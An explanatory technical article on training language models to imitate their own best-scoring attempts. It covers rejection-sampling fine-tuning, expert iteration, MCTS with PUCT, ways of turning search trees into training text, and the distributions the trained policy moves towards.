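# Training language models to imitate the best-scoring trajectories found by search

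## What does it mean to train a model on its best-scoring attempts?

Training on best-scoring attempts is a way to improve a language model using its own output. A developer has the model attempt each of many tasks several times, scores the attempts, discards the poor ones and trains the model to reproduce the rest. The method requires tasks and a way to score attempts, but no worked solutions written by people, so developers use it most where attempts are easy to score, as in mathematics and programming. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues call it a standard method for training agents, which are language models that work through a task by using tools over many turns (*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

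Suppose we ask a language model to combine the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, using each once, to make 24. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Here an action is a token, but it can also be a whole reasoning step or a call to a tool. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the text of the puzzle to the final expression. A *rollout* is a trajectory produced by plain sampling, without going back to compare alternatives. Tree search instead explores several continuations of the same partial attempt and puts more effort into the promising ones.

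A *verifier* is a program or model that scores a trajectory. For this puzzle, it can be a few lines of code that check whether each number appears once and the expression equals 24. A trajectory's total score is its *return*, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The puzzle has at least two quite different solutions, 8 × 3 × (6 − 5) and 6 × 8 ÷ (5 − 3), and both earn a 1. An attempt that reaches a right answer through muddled reasoning also earns a 1, because this verifier checks only the last line.

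### One round of the cycle

Suppose the developer allows eight attempts at the puzzle. One round then goes as follows.

1. Sample eight rollouts from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the verifier on each. Say five fail and three pass.
3. Keep the three that pass.
4. Remove duplicates. Two of the three give 8 × 3 × (6 − 5) in the same words, so one of them goes.
5. Fine-tune the model on the two that remain, together with the survivors from thousands of other puzzles.
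6. Optionally, return to step 1 with the newly trained model.

A single pass through steps 1 to 5 is called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, or RFT. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly, by drawing samples from an easier distribution and rejecting those that fail a test.

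Step 5 is ordinary *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the same procedure that developers apply to human-written examples. It adjusts the model to minimise a cross-entropy loss. In a slightly different notation from that of Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond Human Data*, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})$$

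Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the text of a kept attempt, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_K$. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains all $|\mathcal{D}|$ kept pairs of prompt and attempt, and the loss is an average over them. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_k$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, $y_{<k}$. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training therefore has the strongest effect on tokens in successful attempts that the model gave a low probability. The inner sum covers only the answer, so the model does not learn to write prompts.

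The score doesn't appear in this formula. It only determines which attempts go into $\mathcal{D}$, so rejected attempts contribute nothing to training. That is wasteful on hard tasks, where most attempts fail and many of the failures are partly right. Slinko and colleagues tried to make use of failed attempts in software repair, where an attempt passes if the corrected program passes its tests. They had a second model judge each step of the failed attempts. During training, they kept the bad steps in the context but excluded them from the loss, so that the model would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, plain RFT raised the share of issues resolved by 2.4% and the stepwise version raised it by 3.7%.

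Real runs use many more than eight attempts, and few of the successes come from hard problems. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 attempts at each of 100 counting problems from a model with four billion parameters, 19,200 in all. A program compared each attempt's final integer with the correct one, and any attempt that reached the length limit scored zero. On a mixed set of 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems, 7,961 distinct attempts passed. Only 595 of them, about 7%, came from the hard problems, and five problems had no successful attempts. Keeping every success makes some imbalance unavoidable, because easy problems produce more successes. Singh and colleagues limited it by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

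Removing duplicates matters because most of a model's correct solutions can be repeats. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They counted solutions as duplicates if they had the same equations in the same order. A 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about five distinct ones. Training on the distinct ones raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced nearly 89 correct solutions per question but fewer than three distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before training on them, 54.5% after).

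Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. They also pooled solutions from several models, which gave about 13 distinct solutions per question, and training on these raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3%. That fits their explanation, but the pool also included solutions from stronger models, so variety was not the only thing that changed.

### Which attempts to keep

When the score is 0 or 1, the obvious rule is to keep every correct attempt. Many tasks have graded scores instead, often from a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people will like an answer. "Best-scoring" can then mean several things, and the choice of definition affects which attempts the model is trained on.

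One option is to keep the best attempt at each prompt. Another is to rank the attempts at all prompts together and keep the top few per cent. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored attempts at each. Taking the best per prompt selects attempts that scored 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five overall replaces the 0.6 with a second attempt at the third prompt that scored 0.7, which leaves the fifth prompt out of the training data. Ranking everything together favours prompts on which high scores are easy to get, while the per-prompt rule keeps every prompt but will train on a bad answer when all the attempts at a prompt were bad.

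Requiring a minimum score fixes that last problem. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) scores each piece of reasoning by how much it helps a fixed model predict the right item to recommend. The best candidate goes into the training data only if its score is above zero; otherwise, the example contributes no reasoning.

Another option is to use a threshold alone and keep every attempt that scores above it. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did this for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned several times on one batch of samples, raising the threshold each time, from 0.7 up to 0.99, so that each round used fewer but higher-scoring samples. Singh and colleagues point out that raising the threshold has no effect when the score is pass-or-fail, because every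 threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same attempts.

A pass-or-fail score also makes it hard to "keep the best", because attempts can tie. Three attempts at the puzzle scored 1, so choosing among them requires another criterion. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather-reporting agents, considers only attempts that earn full credit from the verifier, call the tool that the question requires and end in a well-formed answer. It keeps at most two attempts per question for training, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Tie-breaks like these act as a second score, so a model trained on the results will probably become terser as well as more accurate, even if nobody intended that.

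An attempt may also score well by luck, since a single guess can earn full marks. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addresses this for models that choose between actions such as searching and answering. Its method first identifies sequences of actions that reliably score well, then picks the best rollout that follows one of them.

There is little evidence on which selection rule works best. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compares keeping all eligible attempts, keeping only the one the verifier rates highest, and keeping a targeted mixture. In a first run, keeping all eligible attempts gave 60.1% on easy and medium problems, and the targeted mixture gave 42.9% on hard ones. A second run with a different random seed gave 55.7% and 37.0%. Changing the seed alone moved results by four to six points, so a single run can't rank selection rules that differ by less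 than that.

Selection can also be used without training. In *best-of-n*, the system draws *n* rollouts and returns the highest-scoring one to the user. It must repeat the sampling and scoring for every query, whereas fine-tuning on the selected attempts requires them only once.

### From board games to language models

The repeated version of the cycle comes from work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced *expert iteration* and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A slow "expert", a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move, chose good moves. A fast "apprentice", a neural network, learned to predict the search's choices. The apprentice then guided the next search, making it a better expert to imitate. Search with the network's help beat plain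 search in 97% of games. The network doubled the time each search took, but plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original plain search in only 56% of games.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran the same kind of loop at far greater scale. AlphaZero started from random play and within 24 hours beat a world-champion program in each of chess, shogi and Go. Its network learned to match the probabilities that the search gave to the moves in each position, regardless of who won the game. The selection happened inside the search, so no game had to be thrown away.

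In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) cited expert iteration as an inspiration and applied its loop to language models without the tree search. Their model wrote one chain of reasoning per problem, and they added the chain to the training data if it ended in the right answer. Problems the model couldn't solve added nothing to the training data, so progress eventually stalled. To address this, they gave the model a second try with the correct answer as a hint, then deleted the hint before training. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, a model that had scored under 1% even on two-digit sums reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. However, in preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that the hint led to many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

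Four variants followed in 2023. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced graded scores from a reward model and kept the top answer to each prompt, so only the ranking of the scores mattered. Yuan and colleagues named RFT and measured how its benefit grows with the number of distinct solutions. Gulcehre and colleagues added the rising threshold in ReST, and reused each batch of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning because generating samples takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM, which uses no human-written solutions and starts every round of fine-tuning from the base model.

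| Method | Where the attempts come from | What is kept | What each round fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | tree search guided by the latest network | the search's choice of moves | a freshly initialised network |
| STaR | one attempt per problem, plus a hinted retry | correct answers | the original model |
| RAFT | several samples per prompt | the highest score per prompt | the current model |
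| RFT | up to 100 samples per question | all distinct correct solutions | the pre-trained model, once |
| ReST | samples plus the original human data | everything above a rising threshold | the previous model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 samples per problem | up to ten correct solutions per problem | the base model |

Whether repeating the process helps seems to depend on the task. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, Singh and colleagues found that three rounds scored slightly higher (41.9%) than a single round with three times as many samples (40.3%). On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and a second round made the model worse, probably because the training set was small enough to overfit.

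The names in the table refer to nearly the same procedure. Singh and colleagues treat RFT as one round of ReST-EM, and Chaudhry describes ReST and ReST-EM as repeated RFT. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses "rejection fine-tuning" more loosely, for data that a separate teacher model such as GPT-4 writes, so the trained model copies a stronger model's successes instead of its own. The clearest usage reserves RFT for one pass over a model's own independent rollouts, and expert iteration for the repeated cycle, with or without a tree search.

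The method is still in use, often as one stage among several. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, has a rejection-sampling stage between two stages of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from rewards). The model from the first stage makes four attempts per query, and a fresh copy of the pre-trained model learns from the attempts that pass a filter. Tree search is also being used again to generate training text for language models. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work.

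The recipe is simple, but three things about it are unclear. The first is what the training optimises, since the loss rewards similarity to past successes and does not include the return. The second is how it compares with other ways of learning from scored attempts, including those that also use the failures, such as models given a target return and reinforcement learning that draws fresh samples throughout training. The third is when it narrows the range of solutions the model finds. If nine in ten of the kept solutions to the puzzle use 8 × 3 × (6 − 5), the trained model may get better at making 24 but almost stop finding 6 × 8 ÷ (5 − 3).

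## How is a tree search turned into training text?

Independent rollouts can't use one another's results. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of opening the puzzle from the last section (make 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8) with 3 + 5 = 8. That leaves 6, 8 and 8, which cannot make 24, so about four of eight rollouts will fail this way. A tree search uses its early results to choose which steps to explore next, so it can abandon a bad opening sooner.

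The output of a tree search is harder to use than a rollout, which is already text and ready for SFT. A finished tree is a set of branching partial attempts with numbers attached, so the developer has to decide which parts of it become text.

### How the search works

Most of the systems in this area use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). The root of the tree is the prompt, each node below it is a partial attempt, and each branch is a possible next step. In the puzzle, a step is one arithmetic operation. The search repeats a cycle, called a simulation, with four phases:

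1. **Selection.** Start at the root and follow branches, using a fixed rule, until reaching a node that the search has not explored yet.
2. **Expansion.** Have the language model propose several next steps from that node, and add them as branches.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate how promising the node is. The search can complete the attempt with a rollout and run the verifier, or ask a trained value model to predict the final score.
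4. **Backup.** Return to the root along the same path, updating the average score of every branch on the way.

The selection rule that AlphaZero made standard is PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At node $s$, it picks the step

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the simulations that took step $a$ from $s$, or 0 if there are none. $P(s,a)$ is the *prior*, the probability the policy gave the step before any search. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has reached $s$, including the current visit, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken $a$ from there. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours steps with high average scores, and the second favours steps the policy gave a high prior but the search has rarely tried.

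Now take the puzzle with $c = 2$ and three candidate openings. The policy gives 3 + 5 = 8 a prior of 0.5, 6 − 5 = 1 a prior of 0.3, and 5 − 3 = 2 a prior of 0.2. The second and third can both lead to 24. Each evaluation is a rollout that scores 1 or 0. Eight simulations might go like this, with the PUCT score of each opening in the middle columns:

| Simulation | 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Opening taken | Result |
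|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.52 | 0.69 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

In the third simulation, the search goes one level deeper, tries 8 + 3 = 11 after 6 − 5 = 1, and fails. This lowers the average for that opening from 1 to 0.5, which is low enough that the fourth simulation returns to the dead end. By the eighth simulation, the bonus for the unvisited third opening has grown large enough for the search to try it. The search has used two simulations on the dead end, where plain sampling would have used about four.

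The usual summary of such a search is its visit counts, which define a new policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/T}}$$

The sum runs over all candidate steps $b$, and $T$ is a temperature. With $T = 1$ the policy is each step's share of the visits, and as $T$ approaches 0 all the probability goes to the most-visited step. The counts here are 2, 5 and 1, so with $T = 1$ the three openings get 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%. AlphaZero trained its network to match search probabilities computed this way.

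The probability of 5 − 3 = 2 fell from 20% to 12.5%, even though the only simulation that tried it succeeded. The search stopped after eight simulations. A ninth would have tried 5 − 3 = 2 again, because its score is now 1.60, against 1.10 and 1.00 for the others. With few simulations, visit counts partly reflect what the policy already preferred, and training on them can teach a model to avoid a good opening.

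### What to take from a finished tree

The eight simulations could produce at least six different kinds of training data.

| Data taken | In the example | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring path | the solution that opens with 5 − 3 = 2 (average 1.0) | one solution | alternatives, and how often the search tested the path |
| Most-visited path | a solution that opens with 6 − 5 = 1 | the opening with the most testing behind it | less-explored solutions |
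| All successful leaves | five attempts, four of which open with 6 − 5 = 1 | every solution found | failures and visit counts |
| Visit distribution | 25%, 62.5%, 12.5% | the support for each step | why a step is good or bad |
| Preference pairs | 6 − 5 = 1 preferred to 3 + 5 = 8 | which of two steps did better | how much better |
| The whole search | all eight simulations in order | dead ends and recoveries | little, but the text is long and full of wrong steps |

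The first two rows give different solutions in this tree. An average over one visit is weak evidence because a single rollout can succeed by luck, so a search that must choose one move normally takes the most visited. The choice is less obvious for training text, because a verifier has checked both solutions. It depends on whether the developer wants the solution the search visited most or an example of something the model rarely does.

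Training on all successful leaves is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with tree search as the sampler. Duplicates are a bigger problem than with independent samples, because attempts from the same tree share their beginnings. For example, the four successes that begin with 6 − 5 = 1 all multiply 8, 3 and 1 in some order.

The methods in the first five rows use the search to find out what to do, then train the model to do it directly. The method in the last row writes out the whole search, which trains the model to search, including trying a step, noticing that it fails and going back. Gandhi and colleagues introduced this idea for language models in 2024 under the name Stream of Search, training on search traces flattened into ordinary text, mistakes included.

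A model trained on clumsy searches may learn to search clumsily, so *Learning to Better Search with Language Models* (2024) proposes *guided* stream of search. It uses Countdown, a number game like the puzzle but with a different target each time. Each training problem has a known optimal solution, and the method gradually adds that solution's intermediate steps to the model's own search as landmarks. The resulting trace still reads like the model's own exploration but reaches the answer. SFT then trains the model on these traces, and reinforcement learning improves it further.

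A flat trace puts every abandoned branch before whatever comes next, so the model has to read all its earlier dead ends. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) avoids this by splitting the branches into separate texts. The model lists several possible next steps at a node and marks each as viable, a dead end or the goal. Software then copies each viable branch into its own text and continues it there. When the model works on a node, it sees the steps that led to it and the alternatives listed before it at the same point, but nothing from unrelated branches. The training loss is still ordinary cross-entropy, and it covers the dead ends and their markers as well as the solution.

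A Llama-3-8B model trained only on correct solution paths solved 17% of problems in the Game of 24, the same puzzle with other numbers. Training on flat search traces raised that to 47%, and training on trees raised it to 100%. On 20 × 20 grid mazes, after training on 10 × 10 mazes, the success rates were 33.0%, 81.1% and 91.5%, in the same order.

These gains come from tasks that suit the method extremely well. In the Game of 24, a program can enumerate every move and label each dead end correctly. Grade-school word problems have no such tree, so Kim and colleagues built approximate ones from sampled steps plus the known solution. On these problems, training on the flat trace did no better than training on the solution path alone (55.9% against 55.8%), while training on the tree reached 61.6%. The comparison is also unequal in effort, because TSLM searches many branches in its "single attempt",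 while the model trained on solution paths writes one line of reasoning.

### Steps in the tree, tokens in the loss

The rules of chess define a move, but the designer of a tree search over text has to decide what counts as one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort existing systems by this choice in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. A node can hold the whole reasoning so far, a single step, or a complete answer that the search then revises. Smaller steps allow finer guidance, but the tree branches more and takes more compute to explore.

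Single tokens are usually too small a unit for the search. A search over tokens will branch on "but", "however" and "yet", even though the choice may make no difference to the mathematics. Most systems therefore search over steps of perhaps a line each. The SFT loss is still computed per token, which creates several mismatches with the step-level search.

PUCT needs a prior probability for each step, but the model gives probabilities for tokens, so the probability of a step is the product over its tokens. A five-token step with a probability of 0.9 per token comes to 0.59, while a fifty-token step with the same probability per token comes to 0.005. The search would then explore the short step far more simply because it is shorter. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the penalty on long steps, but the result is no longer the probability that the model would write the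 step.

Another problem is that the same move can be worded in different ways, such as "6 − 5 = 1" and "subtract 5 from 6 to get 1". Unless the software merges them, they become separate branches and split the visits between them. The training text then favours whichever wording the search happened to explore.

The loss also spreads a single decision over many tokens. To train on the visit distribution, a developer can include each step in proportion to its visits, which gives

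$$L(\theta) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{k} \log p_\theta(a_k \mid s, a_{<k})$$

where $a_k$ is the $k$-th token of step $a$. This is a legitimate way to match the search's distribution over steps, since the inner sum is the log-probability of the whole step. But in the puzzle, nearly all of the choice lies in the first token: whether the model writes 3, 6 or 5. Once it has written "6 −", the rest is close to automatic. If one step comes with forty tokens of explanation and another with five, the longer one also contributes more terms to the loss, and many of them concern phrasing. Training on complete paths has the same problem. The visit count of a step doesn't tell the loss which of its tokens mattered.

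### Systems that search and then imitate

ReST-MCTS* (2024) and rStar-Math (2025) apply the loop to mathematics. According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, both build trees of partial reasoning traces and use a trained model to evaluate them. In ReST-MCTS*, that model is a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps instead of only the final answer. High-quality traces from the search become training data, and rStar-Math repeats the cycle, as in expert iteration. Mathematical searches of this kind typically use 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 steps.

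The tree can also supply training data for the judge. In the worked example, 6 − 5 = 1 ended with an average of 0.8 and 3 + 5 = 8 with an average of 0. Those averages can serve as labels for a process reward model, so humans don't have to mark individual steps. The labels' accuracy depends on the rollouts, and a good step gets a low label if the current model cannot finish the problem from there.

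*MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses search to train agents for household tasks and online shopping. The model first learns from a small set of expert demonstrations. It then guides a search with up to three actions per node and a maximum depth of ten, while a critic model determines whether to expand each node. The final state scores 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is partly complete and 0 otherwise. Each search took about four minutes on two A100 GPUs and produced 87 training trajectories and 28 preference pairs.

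SFT trains the model to imitate all the successful paths, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then raises the probability of the better action in each pair relative to the worse one. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the trained agent completed 92% of tasks described in text and 87% of tasks presented as images. On the visual tasks, leaving out DPO did not change the success rate but raised the average number of steps from 9.9 to 11.8. DPO mattered more in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where leaving it out lowered the average reward from 0.81 to 0.68.

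Without fine-tuning on search results, the visual success rate fell from 87% to 53%. The weaker agent had learned only from expert demonstrations, so the ablation shows that training on the agent's own successes helps a great deal. It doesn't show whether those successes had to come from tree search, or whether ordinary rollouts would have supplied equally useful ones. For WebShop, the paper lists an agent trained by rejection sampling, with a reward of 0.63, but that agent started from an older model.

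A system other than the language model can do the searching. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) took its searches from EfficientZero, a neural network that had learned four small board games by playing against itself. The network ran 50 simulations at each position. A program then turned the record into text that explains the chosen move, compares it with at most one alternative and sometimes includes the opponent's reply. The program replayed every line of play under the rules of the game and threw out records it could not reproduce. This gave about 15,600 examples, a fifth of which were simple questions about the board.

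The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters, rose from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks after training on board games alone. The model's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%.

The 36.6 in mathematics came from *on-policy self-distillation*, whereas plain SFT on the search text reached only 30.3. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a frozen teacher that can see the search record assigns probabilities for the next token at each step. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model therefore learns from its own mistakes, which the expert's text never contains.

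Search itself probably accounts for little of the gain. Molfetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with moves from a simple rule-based bot that does no searching, and the average still reached 33.9, a gain of 9.8 points compared with 12.5 with search. Some of the gain common to both may come from practice at following a format and finishing with a clear answer, which base models often do badly.

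The effect also varied with the model. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode went from 74.9 to 75.0, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. In unfamiliar games, plain SFT reduced the share of legal moves made by Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode from 100% to 30.6%.

The method suits formal theorem proving better. In a proof language such as Lean, software checks each step, so a finished proof can't be right by luck. The software also shows exactly what remains to be proved. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with an AlphaZero-style search over proof steps and learns from the proofs and disproofs the search finds. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

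ByteDance's BFS-Prover (2025) uses a simpler search. It has no separate value model and always expands the open node that scores highest on the model's own probabilities, corrected for length. After each round, it trains on the proofs it found, leaving out theorems that an easier search could already prove. It also trains on preference pairs in which the losing step is one that Lean rejected. These rejections provide much of the information about bad steps that a value model would otherwise have to estimate.

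### Do trees beat independent samples?

In principle, search can find a correct solution in far fewer steps than independent sampling. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, an independent rollout succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, which means generating about 10,000 steps. If a perfect judge could check each step as it was written, the model would need about two tries per step, or 20 steps in all.

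If the judge cannot tell a good partial attempt from a bad one, sharing beginnings between attempts saves some computing but doesn't make success more likely, and it makes the attempts less varied. The show notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, on rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo, are optimistic about search. They contrast simple reinforcement learning, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, with AlphaGo's search, which offers "a strictly better action every single move". That is a fair description of Go, where the value estimates are good, but it's much less certain for a paragraph of reasoning.

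DeepSeek tried tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. The developers split answers into steps, searched over them with a value model as guide, trained on the results and repeated the cycle, but reported limited success. They explained that text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess, and that a value model that could judge individual steps was hard to train. The final recipe relied on online reinforcement learning, with a stage of rejection sampling from ordinary rollouts. Xu and colleagues agree about the number of continuations and see this as a reason to use search for household agents, which choose among few actions.

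A different diagnosis is that DeepSeek used the wrong selection rule. Feedbagel, a feed aggregator, quotes the programmer Ayush Tambde as crediting this view to a post by Finbarr Timbers. On this account, DeepSeek used UCT, an older rule than PUCT. In the form that Wei and colleagues give in their 2025 survey, UCT picks the step with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

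UCT's exploration bonus does not include the model's prior probability for each step. An untried step has $N(s,a) = 0$ and so an infinite bonus, so the search must try every candidate once before it can return to any of them. This is fine with three candidates but impractical with thousands. PUCT multiplies the bonus by the prior, which lets the search ignore continuations to which the model assigns very low probability.

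However, in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues ran AlphaZero-style search, which uses PUCT, with language models on grade-school word problems and the Game of 24, and found that accuracy fell as they allowed more search. They replaced PUCT with Gumbel sampling, another way of adding randomness to the choice of candidates, and sequential halving, which repeatedly drops the weaker half. Their experiments concern search at answer time, but the same failure would contaminate training data, so a developer who searches each tree more could end up with worse examples for the model to imitate.

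*Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (Tambde, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether search can improve a language model through training. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with four integers. A Korean summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, gives the design and the figures. Each node was a reasoning step between tags, and several searchers explored the same tree at once, with a temporary penalty that steered them onto different paths. Tambde calculated the prior by summing the log-probabilities of each step's tokens and normalising across the candidates, which avoids numerical underflow but still penalises long steps.

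The model started at 3.1%. After training, it scored 11.3% on average over 16 samples per problem, without using search to answer. Best-of-*n* reached 7.7%, and CISPO, a form of online reinforcement learning, reached 8.4%.

This was not plain SFT on the best paths. Tambde trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A pass-or-fail reward made training unstable, so the reward during training depended on how close the answer came:

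$$r = 1 - 2\min\!\left(\frac{|t-p|}{t},\, 1\right)$$

where $t$ is the target and $p$ the number that the model reached. With a target of 24, an answer of 24 earns 1 and an answer of 18 earns 0.5. Evaluation still counted only exact answers. The result therefore supports tree search as a source of training trajectories, but it says little about whether imitation alone would have been enough.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tree search. Tambde first tried grade-school word problems, saw little difference from GRPO (another online method), and moved to Countdown because its combinations of numbers suit search better. In an online discussion of the post, Tambde confirmed that tree search uses more compute per training sample than GRPO. A fair test would give independent sampling the same number of generated tokens. Extra rollouts might close some or all of the gap between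 7.7% and 11.3%.

Most of the literature has the same gap. Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey reports gains of 10–40% from MCTS in mathematics and programming, but the baseline is greedy decoding, where the model makes one attempt and always picks the most likely next token. Any method that makes dozens of attempts and has a reliable verifier should beat this baseline.

In *DeepSearch 1.5B*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues put tree search inside reinforcement learning and report that it was 5.7 times more compute-efficient than continuing the ordinary training for longer. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through long reinforcement learning, so further ordinary rollouts may have added little. This favours tree search in the comparison, and the figure may not carry over to a model at the start of its training.

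## What distribution does the trained model move towards?

The score affects training only by determining which attempts are kept, whether they come from a search tree or from independent rollouts. The effect of this selection on the policy is easiest to work out if we assume that the developer draws unlimited rollouts and the trained model fits the kept ones perfectly. Neither assumption holds in real training, but together they allow exact answers.

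### Three targets

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the old policy gives to attempt $y$ at prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the attempt's score, 1 or 0. The success rate $p$ is the total probability of all correct attempts. If the developer keeps only successes, the training data follow the distribution

$$\pi_+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p}$$

This is the old policy conditioned on success. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the data, so a perfect fit gives exactly $\pi_+$. Failed attempts drop to zero, and every correct attempt grows by the same factor, $1/p$. The relative odds of two correct attempts therefore do not change:

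$$\frac{\pi_+(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_+(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Suppose the model solves the puzzle from the first section 10% of the time, with 8 × 3 × (6 − 5) in 9% of attempts and 6 × 8 ÷ (5 − 3) in 1%. After a perfect fit, it gives the first solution in 90% of attempts and the second in 10%. The rarer solution is ten times as common as before, but the other is still nine times as common as it is.

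The same holds for lucky attempts, which reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. If they were a fifth of the correct attempts before training, they are still a fifth after training, but their share of all output has risen from 2% to 20%. Removing duplicates is a deliberate change to the target. With one copy of each solution in the data, the two solutions would get 50% each.

*Best-of-n* leads to a different target. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its distribution for the case where no two attempts have the same score:

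$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^n - F^-(y \mid x)^n$$

Here $F(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a fresh rollout scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ rollouts scores higher than $y$. Subtracting the chance that all of them score lower leaves the chance that $y$ is the best-scoring rollout.

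The third target comes from reinforcement learning, where developers often maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second expression is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the old policy times the exponential of the scaled score:

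$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

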